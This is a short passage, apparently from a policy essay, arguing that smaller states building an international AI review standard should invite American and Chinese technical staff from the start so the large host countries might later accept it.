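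The large hosts might join such a review later if each wanted evidence about the other. They would be more likely to join if the standard already existed and neither had written it. But a standard that smaller states developed alone might not fit developers hundreds of times larger than their own, and American and Chinese officials could reject it for that reason. It would therefore make sense to invite technical staff from both countries from the start, even if their governments refused to be audited.
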